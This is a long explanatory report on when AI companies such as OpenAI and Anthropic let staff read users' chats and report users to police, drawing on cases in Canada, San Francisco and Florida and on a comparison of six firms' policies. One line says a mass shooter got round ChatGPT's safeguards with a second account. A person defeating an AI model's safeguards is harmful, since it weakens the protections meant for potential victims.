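# How Much Suspicion Should Let an AI Company Read or Report a User's Chats

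## What happens between an automated flag and a call to the police?

Companies that run AI chatbots keep the conversations on their own servers and use software to scan what users write for signs of violence, harassment, weapons-making and other breaches of their rules. Employees or contractors read some of the conversations the software flags. In a small number of cases, the company then reports the user to the police or another authority without having been asked about that person. OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, made more than 200 such reports between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company did not say which countries' authorities received them, how many led to an arrest, or how the number compares with earlier quarters.

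This screening covers ChatGPT's users, whom OpenAI counted at more than 900 million a week in February 2026 (*An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026) and 1.2 billion by September (*DevDay 2026 Recap*). At the September figure, 200 reports in a quarter come to about one for every six million weekly users. Most of a company's responses to worrying conversations therefore stop well short of calling the police, and the user may never notice them.

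Information systems researchers in Seoul divide the process into five stages: conversation, detection, review, referral and subsequent use (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026, *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*). The division draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's argument that information always passes from one party to another on certain terms, and that changing the recipient or the terms creates a different flow, which needs its own justification. For example, a patient who tells a doctor about a drinking habit has accepted that flow, but passing the same information to an employer would need a separate justification, even if every word is accurate.

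### One conversation, five stages

Martin, an invented user, has lost his job in a warehouse. Late on a Tuesday he writes to a chatbot that his former supervisor has ruined his life and that he could kill the man. On Thursday he asks for help with a letter to an employment lawyer. On Saturday he mentions that he has bought a rifle, and a little later he asks what time the late shift at a warehouse usually ends.

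**Conversation.** Martin is writing to a model, the program that produces the replies, and not to a person. The model processes his words to answer him, and the company stores them. The worst that can happen to him at this stage is a refusal or a suggestion that he call a helpline. Cheon and colleagues start from the baseline that the company may use the text to reply, and that anyone who wants to use it for something else must justify doing so. They acknowledge that this baseline is their own normative choice and doesn't come from asking users. The five stages still hold if a company objects that its terms of service announce monitoring from the start, because the baseline determines only who must justify a use.

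**Detection.** The company also runs Martin's messages through programs that search for danger or rule-breaking. Many of these are classifiers, which sort text into categories such as "threat" and "no threat". If his messages match closely enough, the software attaches an automated flag, which marks a conversation or account that may break the rules or signal danger. A question about shift times would be unlikely to trigger a flag on its own, but it might alongside Tuesday's outburst and the rifle. OpenAI likewise notes in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that some risks become clear only across a long conversation or several conversations.

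No person has read anything yet, and Martin usually notices nothing, but software can act on its own. At the end of October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems to be fixating on violence, and that it might pause an account after several such endings (Constantin 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

**Review.** In human review, company staff or contractors read a flagged conversation. This is the first time a stranger knows what Martin wrote. The reviewer tries to determine whether he has broken the company's rules and whether he may hurt someone, and may read the surrounding conversation as well as the flagged lines. Thursday's letter to the lawyer now matters because it suggests that Martin is pursuing his grievance by ordinary means.

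A reviewer can dismiss the flag, in which case nothing happens to Martin. The company can also warn him, restrict what he may do or close his account. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists all of these measures, and the company lets users appeal. If the signs look serious, the case may go on to an in-depth investigation, a second, broader review in which people examine the account's history and rate the risk. They can then read things Martin wrote months earlier about his health, marriage or debts, which have no bearing on the supervisor.

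Closing the account is more likely to protect the company's service than the supervisor, because Martin would still have the rifle and could keep planning with another chatbot or without one. For this reason, Cheon and colleagues accept that warnings and bans cannot deal with every case.

A company makes a **referral** when it reports a user to the police or another authority without having been asked. It sends all or part of the conversation, along with account information that can help officers identify a user such as Martin. Officers may then telephone him, knock on his door, arrest him or decide that no action is needed. The authority that receives the report may also pass it to another. In a Brazilian case that Rijo describes, OpenAI gave information about a user to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

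Martin may well first hear of the referral from the officers. Cheon and colleagues read the public documents of six large US companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI) and found that no company promises to tell users after referring them.

**Subsequent use.** The police can hand the conversation to prosecutors, who can put it before a court. By then the purpose has moved from preventing harm to punishing someone, and the company no longer controls the text. Prosecutors might use Martin's messages as evidence of another offence, such as illegal possession of the rifle, or charge him over the messages themselves. Some laws against threats apply only if another person received the threat or could have seen it, so words typed only to a chatbot may not qualify. A user can be detained long before a court decides that question. The Brazilian user, whose lawyer denies his guilt,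 spent 54 days in custody.

### Warrants, emergency requests and alerts to relatives

A company can also disclose a user's chats, or information about them, in other ways that are easy to confuse with a referral. These differ from a referral in who first became suspicious and who receives the information.

Suppose the supervisor had complained to the police about Martin. A detective who already suspected him could ask a judge for a search warrant and serve it on the company. Under its policy on government requests, in force since January 2026, OpenAI gives US authorities the content of chats only in response to a valid warrant or its equivalent, except in emergencies. It releases other account data in response to lesser legal process, such as a subpoena. It supplies only the data the document specifies and normally tells the user beforehand, unless the law forbids that or notice would be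 dangerous or counterproductive. Here the suspicion started outside the company, and a judge examined it before anyone opened the chats. In a referral, the company forms the suspicion itself by applying its own criteria to private text, and the police receive the conversation without a judge having reviewed the case.

A detective who believes there is no time to find a judge can submit a written emergency request. The detective must give a name and contact details, describe the emergency, and explain why a warrant would come too late and how the data would help avert the harm. OpenAI then decides whether it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. This discretion makes an emergency request closer to a referral than a warrant is, although the police still have to ask first.

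Referrals no longer seem rare compared with these older channels. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports that governments sent the company 146 requests for content, 28 emergency requests and 620 requests for other data in the first half of 2026. The content and emergency requests total 174 in six months, compared with more than 200 referrals in the following three months. The comparison is rough because one request can cover several accounts and the periods differ.

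Far more reports concern child sexual abuse material. US law requires companies to report this material to a national clearing house once they know of it, and OpenAI filed 126,597 such reports in the same half-year. But the law mostly lets companies decide whether to report threats of violence.

Alerts to relatives and friends work differently because the recipient is meant to help and cannot arrest anyone. Adult ChatGPT users can name a person whom OpenAI may notify if they seem to be in serious danger of harming themselves. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), software flags the conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that a notice may go out, and a trained reviewer checks the case. The contact then receives a short message that gives the general reason for concern but includes none of the chat. The user can remove the contact at any time.

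Teenagers have less say. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) announced alerts for parents who supervise their child's Instagram account, sent when the child's conversation with the Meta AI chatbot suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. OpenAI already alerted parents with linked accounts about self-harm, and since July 2026 it has also told them when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, Constantin reported.

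The distinction between an alert and a referral is less clear when the recipient is an emergency service. Meta is building a way to contact emergency services when an adult's or teenager's conversation with its chatbot points to an imminent suicide. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and did so more than 19,000 times in the year before it announced the chatbot plan. First responders then carry out wellness checks, which are visits to see whether the person is safe. In many parts of the United States, police officers make these visits. This report counts such contact as a referral because, although the purpose is care, a public authority receives the information without having asked for it.

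### Harmless people reported, dangerous people missed

Whoever handles Martin's conversation has to decide whether it justifies going further. The threshold is how strong the evidence must be before the next step. It may be a numerical score above which software flags a conversation, a written rule that a reviewer follows, or only the reviewer's sense of what looks serious.

A harmless man or a dangerous one could have written Martin's messages, and the company would see the same text either way. The harmless man hunts deer every November, had been saving for the rifle since spring, and wants to catch a friend after the late shift to get his tools back. The dangerous man intends to shoot the supervisor in the car park. If the company treats the hunter as dangerous, that is a false positive, meaning a harmless conversation or person wrongly marked as a danger. If it dismisses the other man's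 messages, that is a false negative, meaning a real danger that passes as harmless.

A low threshold catches more of the hunters, but also more people who are writing crime fiction, role-playing or venting. The police will question some of these people about things they never meant to do. Cheon and colleagues also see a wider harm, because people who cannot tell what will get them reported may say less, even when they want help. Their evidence is indirect, since it concerns reactions to government surveillance, such as a fall in visits to privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles after Edward Snowden's disclosures about US intelligence agencies. Nobody has yet shown that chatbot users react in the same way.

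If a company sets a high threshold for calling the police, it reports fewer harmless users but misses more attackers. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

Moving the threshold up or down reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the company needs better evidence, which usually means that someone reads more of what the user wrote, leaving the user with less privacy. A reviewer can correct the software's false positives by dismissing the flags, but its false negatives tend to stay hidden because a conversation without a flag ordinarily doesn't reach a reviewer unless a later message sets off the software or another person complains.

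Some companies say whether they would rather risk a false alarm or a missed danger. When a teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent, and it concedes that some of these alerts will be sent without real cause for concern. That may be defensible when a person has read the chat and the result is a message to a parent, but it doesn't by itself justify sending an officer to someone's home on equally uncertain evidence.

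Cheon and colleagues would not call the police about a user who angrily writes of wanting to kill people but mentions no means, time or preparation. They would call the police about a user who writes that he will attack a particular person tonight with a knife he already has, if a human reader finds the threat credible in context. Martin's case is less clear and falls between these two. He has named a target and bought a weapon, but he has never written that he plans to use the weapon against that target. How much evidence should a company need before its software flags his conversation, before an employee reads it, before an investigator goes through the rest of his account, and before anyone calls the police?

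## What have the known cases shown?

Martin is invented, but three real conversations are public in enough detail to trace most of the way from the first message to the outcome. OpenAI read the first conversation and closed the user's account but did not call the police. The user later killed eight people. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported the users in the other two. One says he was joking, and the other reportedly told investigators that she uses Claude as a diary.

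### Tumbler Ridge: read, banned and not reported

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia, described gun violence scenarios to ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems, which scan for misuse that may further violence, flagged the account. "Scenarios" could mean a short story, a game, a fantasy or a rehearsal, and the people who read the conversation next had to work out which.

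O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described that review in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. The reviewers found a violation of the company's rules, and OpenAI closed the account that month. It also considered a referral but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold then required.

The Wall Street Journal found that about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported from the same investigation that some of them read the messages as a sign of real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to contact the police. The leaders decided against it, applying a rule that allows referrals only for imminent risk. OpenAI's stated reason for the rule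 is that alerting the police more widely could itself cause harm.

Those employees could see the account but not what was happening at home, where the police had already been involved. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which also serves as the local force in Tumbler Ridge, said after the attack that officers had gone to the family's home several times over mental health concerns. They had once seized guns there and later returned them to their owner. A referral in June 2025 would have let the police consider the account alongside that history. It might not have saved anyone, because officers could have spoken to her, found no offence and closed the file months before the attack.

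In February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, injured about 25 others and then killed herself. OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the attack. Once her name was public, the company discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account and shared that with the police too. OpenAI's system for catching people who return after a ban for violence had not caught her. According to later reporting, she had also got round ChatGPT's safeguards.

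The usual explanation of the case, that the software and the reviewers did their jobs and only the threshold failed, fairly describes the first account but fits the second less well. The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT, and OpenAI seems never to have reached the point of deciding whether to call the police about her second account. O'Leary does not say when she used that account or what she wrote there, so we can't tell whether it held the plainer evidence that the reviewers had not found in June.

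OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, and O'Leary told the minister that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. This is weak evidence of what a reviewer would do with similar messages from a stranger, because she wrote it in the month of the killings, to a government that was demanding changes, when everyone involved knew what the user had gone on to do. She also says that work with outside experts on the new criteria began "several months" earlier, which was before the attack, but she mentions no effort to go back over accounts that OpenAI had closed under the old rule. A company that loosens its threshold would have to reread the conversations it had already dismissed to find any that now meet it.

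### San Francisco: a threat against the company's own chief executive

On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a Claude user wrote that he had bought an AR-15, a semi-automatic rifle, and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. At nine o'clock the following Tuesday morning, Anthropic notified the San Francisco police and told officers that the man intended to kill its employees. It also banned his account. The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, obtained the police report and published the story on 4 September. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises the Standard's findings. The man told the Standard that he had been joking. Police had neither arrested nor charged him when the story appeared.

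More than three and a half days passed between the message and the call. Perhaps nobody read the message until after the weekend, and the review was too slow for a man who really had a rifle and a target. Or perhaps somebody read it on Friday and the company spent the weekend deciding what to do, which is hard to reconcile with believing an attack was imminent. Anthropic said its safeguards process had worked as intended. Brinsa complains that outsiders cannot see who made each decision, how quickly, or by what standard, though he doesn't argue that the company should have kept quiet.

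Anthropic refused to show the officers the messages, citing an internal policy, according to Boguslaw, an investigative reporter writing for *The American Prospect*. He objects that the company reported a man for what he had typed and then withheld the evidence. Withholding the text has some merit, because it keeps the rest of a private conversation out of police files unless a judge orders its release. But a threat differs from a joke mostly in tone and context, and the police had Anthropic's conclusion that the man intended to kill but not the messages it was based on.

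Anthropic was also the intended victim. Any business that learns of a death threat against its staff may call the police, and few people would ask it to apply a careful threshold first. But most businesses don't find such threats by screening their customers' private writing. Anthropic also told The Wall Street Journal in July that it follows concerning behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process", and the newspaper found that the company was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents it had reported to the police. Boguslaw does not say whether the San Francisco user was one of them. If he was, Anthropic's security staff may have had reasons for alarm unrelated to his chat, and the public record gives a poor picture of the evidence behind the referral.

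The staff had reason to be nervous. Within days of the August messages, guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said that an executive would be killed. The incident is not evidence of whether the Claude user meant what he wrote, but it makes such messages harder to dismiss in general. The August case doesn't show whether Anthropic would act as readily when a user threatens a stranger, though the next case suggests that it would.

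### Florida: a diary entry and a felony charge

At 5.10 a.m. on Saturday 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude, "I'm going to shoot up the sheriff's right the [expletive] now." At 1.07 the next morning, she also allegedly wrote that this was the last chance and that she had got a new gun that day. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) takes the wording from an account of the arrest report.

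Investigators wrote in that report that Anthropic monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content. The statements were so severe that they went to a human review team, which reported them to law enforcement (Constantin, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, 2026). The reviewer had judged the threat credible, according to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026). Deputies from the Lee County Sheriff's Office, the office named in the messages, detained her at home without incident. The published accounts do not give the hour of the flag, the review or the call, but court records date the felony charge to 30 September, so all of it happened within about four days.

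The charge, making a written threat of violence, carries up to 15 years in prison, and booking records list a $10,000 bond, according to International Business Times UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (2026). The court appointed a public defender and set the arraignment, where the defendant answers the charge, for 2 November. Press accounts up to the start of December report no plea or verdict.

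The woman's intent is less certain than the charge suggests. Her remark about using AI as a diary reached the public through the sheriff, Carmine Marceno, who relayed it to a local broadcaster. Even if he relayed it accurately, it bears only on whether she expected anyone to read her words, and people can write things in a diary that they fully intend to do. The timing of the messages is also ambiguous. She had written "right now" but was still writing to Claude nearly a day later, which makes the first message look more like rage than a plan. But the second message added a weapon. Officers could check whether she had really bought one, and TechSpot's summary of the arrest mentions no gun at her home.

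Her expectation of privacy also matters to the prosecution, because Florida's statute, like some others, applies only if another person may view the threat. Claude is not a person, and in the published story the only human who read the text was the reviewer who received it through Anthropic's monitoring. A prosecutor can answer that the company tells users it may review and share what they write.

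Long before anyone applied the statute to a chatbot, three legal experts in WINK News' *Felony or free speech* (2022) called it poorly written and said it lacked elements that protect constitutional rights. By then, the same sheriff's office had used it to arrest more than 50 children since 2016, so a company that reports a user to Lee County is reporting to an office with a record of arrests over written threats. In San Francisco, where officers had Anthropic's summary but not the messages, the user was still free when the story came out. The Florida messages were more explicit, so the comparison isn't exact, but a reviewer who considers only the strength of the evidence will overlook how the office that receives the report can affect what happens to the user.

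### The least explicit messages came before the killings

In explaining OpenAI's looser criteria, O'Leary said that a dangerous user may never mention the target, means or timing of an attack. According to the arrest report, the Florida messages included all three. The San Francisco user named a target and claimed to have the means, but the published summaries mention no date or time. In Van Rootselaar's case, OpenAI's reviewers saw scenarios involving guns but found no credible or imminent plan. Her conversation was probably the least explicit of the three, but it is the only one that preceded an attack.

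Van Rootselaar's case shows that someone can go on to kill without first writing a plan in their chats that a reviewer would recognise. It doesn't show that vague messages are more dangerous than explicit ones. The press looked for her chats because she had killed people, but had no such reason to look for the chats of everyone else who described shootings to ChatGPT that June. One case also can't show how many attackers a company would miss by waiting for a recognisable plan, or how many harmless people it would report by asking for less.

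The two Anthropic cases raise a different problem, because the company had already decided that the evidence was strong enough. A reviewer had a statement of intent and a claim about a gun, and reading more text of the same kind might not have shown whether the writer meant it. Evidence from outside the conversation can be more useful. In a case in Palm Beach County, Florida, OpenAI gave federal agents two months of chats in which a man allegedly described plans to kidnap and kill a 21-year-old woman. According to The Daily Wire, he also wrote that he had texted her threats, along with photographs of weapons and zip ties. The police can ask to see the woman's phone, and if the texts are there, the case no longer depends on what he typed to a chatbot.

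Outside evidence can also reduce suspicion. Another user, in South Korea, threatened Anthropic's headquarters in a conversation with Claude, and the company passed his messages and data to the FBI. South Korean police visited him and found no dangerous materials, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police*. The search made an attack look less likely, but it required a police visit. A company cannot search a house, so if it reports people to learn whether they are armed, police will visit some unarmed people.

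### Why three cases give no error rate

How a case turns out affects whether the public hears of it, so a tally of the known cases is unreliable, whether it counts one miss and two false alarms or one miss and two successes.

| | The user would have attacked | The user would never have attacked |
|---|---|---|
| **The company calls the police** | If officers prevent the attack, nothing happens, and the call may look like a false alarm | The public may hear of it if there is an arrest or the user talks to a reporter |
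| **The company does not call** | The public may hear of it after the attack, if the chats come to light | The public hardly ever hears of it |

Calculating the share of referrals that concern harmless people requires both counts in the upper row, and calculating the share of attackers the company fails to report requires both counts in the left-hand column. Tumbler Ridge is one case in the lower left, an attacker the company did not report. The San Francisco and Florida cases belong in the upper row, but nobody knows whether the people involved were harmless.

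Time may not settle that. If the San Francisco user never hurts anyone, he may have been joking, or the police and the publicity may have deterred him. Whether he was harmless or dangerous, he would have good reason to tell a reporter it was a joke. A verdict in Florida wouldn't settle it either. A conviction would establish that the woman made a threat covered by the statute, not that she would have carried it out, and an acquittal might depend on whether anyone else could view her messages.

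The publicised cases are also a tiny share of all cases. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*, counted the Florida conversation as at least the third of its kind to reach the police since August. OpenAI made 200 or more referrals over roughly the same months, and most of the people referred have never appeared in a news story. Some may have been about to kill someone, while police may have questioned others about a short story.

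The largest gap is in the lower right of the table, among users whose chats a company read, whom it decided not to report, and who gave it no later cause for concern. Suppose that OpenAI's reviewers closed ten accounts in June 2025 over messages much like Van Rootselaar's, and that she was the only one of the ten who went on to attack anybody. Reporting all ten would have sent the police to nine harmless people, and many people would accept that for a chance of stopping her. If there were 10,000 such accounts, the police would have been sent to 9,999 harmless people. O'Leary does not give the number in her letter, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its leaders applied a bad rule or a defensible one that failed in a very rare case.

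## What do AI companies say about when they read and report?

If Martin had wanted to know, before he typed anything, what would get him reported to the police, he would have had to search through privacy policies, terms of service, safety notices and help pages. At most companies, he still would not have found out. The table gives the main wording that six companies had in force in October 2026. OpenAI's wording comes from its April 2026 notice on community safety, and Cheon and colleagues document the wording of the other five.

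| Company | When a person may read a chat | When the company may report a user |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | After software flags a conversation or account, trained staff assess it "in context" | When conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |
| **Anthropic** | Systems may "flag Inputs or Outputs for harmful content"; no mention of a human reader | To "prevent serious harm to any person or to property"; also "at our sole discretion" |
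| **Google** | Human reviewers "review some of the data", for purposes such as improving and protecting the service | To protect "the rights, property or safety of Google, our users, or the public" |
| **Microsoft** | Terms mention automated and human review | To prevent "danger of death or serious physical injury"; also when it, its staff or a customer "is the victim of a crime" |
| **Meta** | "In some cases"; review may be "automated or manual (human)" | In situations "such as" emergencies, suspicious activity and violations of its terms |
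| **xAI** | For "specific business purposes", including better features and "potential misuse" | To protect rights, property or "the personal safety of SpaceXAI, its customers, or any person" |

The companies' rules cover different harms. OpenAI limits its reports to violence against other people. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (called SpaceXAI in its own policy) list property or legal rights alongside life and safety, so under their wording a threat to burn down an empty warehouse could be enough for a report. Meta names seven situations in which it may share information with the police, but it introduces them with "such as", so there may be others.

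The companies are less clear about how sure they must be. Anthropic, Google and Meta require a good-faith belief that sharing is necessary, which rules out reporting someone out of spite but not on thin evidence. One reviewer might form that belief about Martin after Tuesday's outburst and another only after he mentioned the rifle, and both would have followed the rule. Microsoft writes "where we believe", and xAI states no degree of belief.

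Anthropic also passes on information about matters other than threats to life. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, influence campaigns and cyberattacks. Anthropic writes that it shared intelligence with the authorities "where appropriate" but doesn't explain when that is.

### OpenAI's test moved from planning to risk

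OpenAI has published more than the others, so readers can follow how its rule changed. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) appeared in August, two months after the company closed Van Rootselaar's account. Most of the notice concerns users in mental distress, but one paragraph deals with users who seem to be planning to harm someone else. A small team reads these users' conversations and can ban their accounts. If the team finds "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI "may refer" the case to the police. The company said it was not then referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

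By February 2026, when O'Leary wrote to the Canadian government, the criteria no longer required a user to have mentioned the target, means or timing of an attack. OpenAI repeated this in its April notice. It called the criteria "flexible" and said mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

According to O'Leary, reviewers in June 2025 looked for credible and imminent *planning*. The August notice required an imminent *threat*, and the April notice an imminent and credible *risk*. OpenAI's sentence about flexibility extends to a "potential risk of imminent and credible violence". Each version requires less evidence in the text than the one before, because a reader can find a plan in a text, but a risk is an estimate of what someone will do later, and almost any angry message carries a potential one. Company notices aren't drafted like statutes, so their exact wording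 shouldn't be given too much weight. On the other hand, "may refer" became "we notify", which reads more like a commitment to act.

The April rule also leaves unclear how a reviewer should decide that violence is imminent if the user has not said when it will happen. Someone who has just bought a weapon, given away his belongings and written a farewell may be close to acting even if he never mentions a date, but OpenAI doesn't say which signs count. Cheon and colleagues worry that the change may push referral "into the realm of prediction", so that the company reports people for what they might do rather than for plans their conversations reveal. This is a serious objection, but a reviewer who insisted on a stated plan would have passed over Van Rootselaar a second time.

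Much now depends on the individual reviewer, as Martin's case shows. He has named a target and bought a rifle but has never said that he will attack. In August 2025, a reviewer could reasonably have concluded that he posed no imminent threat. Under the April notice, a reviewer could reach the same conclusion or call the police, and Martin could not show from the published text that either decision was wrong.

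At the end of October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter and promised a regular Community Safety Report. In the same post, it restricted what ChatGPT will say about past mass attacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that the model will no longer reconstruct an attack or explain how the attacker got his weapons, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. Such a limit needs no threshold of suspicion, because it applies to everyone and nobody has to read a chat to enforce it. The drawback is that historians, novelists and students get less detail than before.

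### Two hundred referrals out of how many?

OpenAI's 200 referrals reveal little about its threshold without the number of cases the company considered. If its staff carried out 400 in-depth investigations in the quarter, a user whose chats reached an investigator had an even chance of being reported to the police. If they carried out 40,000, the chance was one in 200. The published figure also doesn't show whether the software flagged a few thousand conversations or millions.

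OpenAI's figures also leave out what the police found. If they found real preparations for violence in 150 of the 200 cases, most people would probably want the company to carry on, and perhaps to report more. If they found them in only five, officers also questioned about 195 people who were not preparing violence. Rijo points out that OpenAI does not separate threats against particular people from broader plots. Without figures for earlier quarters, nobody outside the company can check whether the looser criteria led to more referrals.

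OpenAI says that its referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and links to two news stories as support. One concerns a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. The other covers the Brazilian case, in which police arrested a 36-year-old farmer whose chats over two months allegedly contained plans to murder his eight-year-old son and attack the police. He left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so he was detained around 20 June. OpenAI therefore presumably reported him before the third quarter began, which would mean he is not one of the 200.

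The farmer's lawyer denies that his client is guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, it is a serious gap, because a man who writes "and then what would I do?" may be pursuing a plan or responding to a story ChatGPT has just suggested, and an officer would need to see the replies to know which.

OpenAI's first Community Safety Report is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026, so it could supply the missing numbers for these same 200 referrals. The company has promised anonymised examples, "relevant data" and "meaningful findings", with an update every six months. Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. The most useful figures would be how many conversations the software flagged, how many a person read, how many went to an in-depth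 investigation and how many the company reported. OpenAI has all of these in its records, but it may not know what happened to the people it reported unless the police tell it.

### What it takes for a person to read a chat

Human review must reach more users than referral does, yet the companies say even less about when a person may start reading.

OpenAI described what triggers human review in four ways within nine months. In August 2025, it said reviewers would read the conversations of users it detected "planning to harm others". The following month, in a statement on teenagers' safety and privacy, it argued that conversations with AI deserve the same protection as those with a doctor or lawyer. It made an exception for "the most critical risks", such as threats to someone's life, plans to harm others or a massive cyberattack, which might go to human review. By April 2026, software was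 looking for any sign of a breach of OpenAI's rules, and trained staff were assessing the accounts and conversations it flagged. The rules also cover harassment, damage to property and attempts to get round ChatGPT's safeguards. In May, on its content moderation page, OpenAI wrote only that its team "may review flagged content".

Perhaps the practice never changed and different people described it differently. But the September statement would lead a user to expect a stranger to read his chats only if something very grave were at stake, while the April notice would lead him to expect it after any flag. He wouldn't learn from either how strong the signs must be before the software flags a chat. O'Leary promised the Canadian government that OpenAI would periodically assess the thresholds its software uses to detect potential violence, but she gave no figure. A bare score would mean little to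 an outsider. Knowing how many flagged conversations the reviewers dismiss as harmless would help more, since it would show how often strangers read private text needlessly.

OpenAI has separate wording for the next step, an in-depth investigation, which it opens when a case presents "indicators of potentially serious, real-world harm". Its staff then rate the risk using "structured criteria". Cheon and colleagues looked for those criteria in the company's public documents but did not find them.

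At some companies, a person may read a user's chat without suspecting the user of anything. Google tells users of its chatbot Gemini that human reviewers, including some employed by contractors, look at part of the data it collects, partly to improve the service. xAI's staff may review users' messages to improve its features. A reviewer checking the quality of Gemini's answers could therefore read Martin's letter to the employment lawyer even though nobody suspected him of anything. If the same reviewer came across Tuesday's outburst, the company would have found a possible threat without any automated flag. None of the wording that Cheon and colleagues reproduce covers what should happen next.

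The Anthropic policies in the study do not mention human review before a referral. The public learned of this review from the arrest report in the Florida case.

OpenAI says that staff who review users' chats have limited access, work inside secure systems and owe a duty of confidentiality. These rules reduce the risk that reviewers will misuse or leak what they read, but they don't affect whether reviewers had good enough grounds to read it.

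### The same documents, read two ways

Cheon and colleagues compared the six companies' documents more systematically. In October 2026 they collected privacy policies, terms of use, safety notices and documents on government requests, and kept the 27 that were relevant to referral. They left out rules on child sexual abuse material and anything that applied only when the authorities had asked first. Three of the four authors then independently judged each company on eight points, such as whether it limits referrals to imminent harm and whether it names the kind of information it sends. In the final round, all three agreed on 41 of the 48 judgments, or 85 percent, and they settled the other seven by a two-to-one majority.

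The three evaluators easily agreed that none of the six companies says whether it tells a user after a referral. They differed over how serious the harm must be, how fully a company explains its procedure in advance and how far it limits what it hands over, and on the last of these they were unanimous for only three companies. Cheon and colleagues also acknowledge that all three evaluators followed the same guidelines, so their agreement shows that they applied the guidelines consistently, not that the guidelines were right.

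OpenAI was the most specific of the six companies. It alone limited referrals to physical danger and to imminent risks, said that people decide whether to refer, and set out the steps from flag to referral. It was also the only one to exclude self-harm from police referrals. It said this in August 2025, and the evaluators treated the statement as still in force. Microsoft was the only company to say that it limits how much it sends, though "limited information" can still be more than the police need.

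No company required that the intended victim be identifiable, and none stated in any document which facts lead to a referral or whether the criteria vary by country, although O'Leary had promised to refine OpenAI's criteria with the "Canadian context" in mind. Five companies promise, with exceptions, to tell users about government requests for their data. Google also promises to send a late notice if it learns that an emergency has passed. It could also send users a late notice after making a referral on its own initiative.

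Much of OpenAI's lead depends on which of its documents counts. The April notice is narrow, but under the privacy policy updated in September 2026, OpenAI may share personal data with government authorities to defend its "rights or property", or if it determines "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms or the law. If Martin wrote that he meant to steal tools from the warehouse, the policy would cover him but the notice would not.

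The evaluators' findings on OpenAI depended on how they weighed general documents against specific ones. In the first round, they treated the broad clauses as powers the companies had kept, and all three found that OpenAI had not confined referrals to imminent or physical danger. They then decided that a document specifically about referral takes priority over a general one, and revisited the seven judgments this affected. Reading the same text, all three now found that OpenAI had confined referrals to such danger.

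If the broad policies take priority, no company limits referrals to imminent harm, and Microsoft no longer gets credit for limiting what it sends. OpenAI still gets credit for human decisions, for describing the procedure and for excluding self-harm. Whichever policies take priority, no company names the decisive facts, requires an identifiable victim or promises notice afterwards, so these are the study's most secure findings.

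The notice is probably the better guide to what OpenAI does from day to day, because the company wrote it to explain this practice. But a user who wants to know what OpenAI has given up the right to do should read the privacy policy, which is newer and contains no promise to stay within the notice. Cheon and colleagues chose to give the more specific document priority, and they acknowledge that no company has said it does the same.

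Similar doubts apply to Microsoft and Anthropic. Microsoft's passage about emergencies comes from a company-wide question-and-answer page, and nothing in the documents confirms that it applies to conversations with its chatbot, Copilot. Without that page, Microsoft would not count as mentioning danger to life at all. Anthropic's policy on government requests mentions "imminent physical harm or death", but the evaluators did not count this because it seems to concern cases in which the police have already asked. If it also covers reports that the company makes unprompted, Anthropic names imminent danger as one ground for referral, but it still has its broader powers.

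### Why companies leave the boundary open

Cheon and colleagues suggest that companies stay vague because they cannot specify every danger in advance, a narrow rule may miss a real attack, and they want to avoid liability. The first two reasons have some merit. If OpenAI had published a rule that required a target, a weapon and a date, it would have had to break the rule or ignore any user who left one out. But a company can publish the facts that usually decide a case, and the conditions for exceptions, without claiming that the list is complete.

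Companies may also fear that a published rule would teach dangerous users what to leave out. Cheon and colleagues ask only for the deciding facts, so the detection algorithm could stay secret. That answers most of the worry, since anyone planning a shooting can already guess that naming a victim and a date could draw attention. A careful attacker might still learn something useful from the details.

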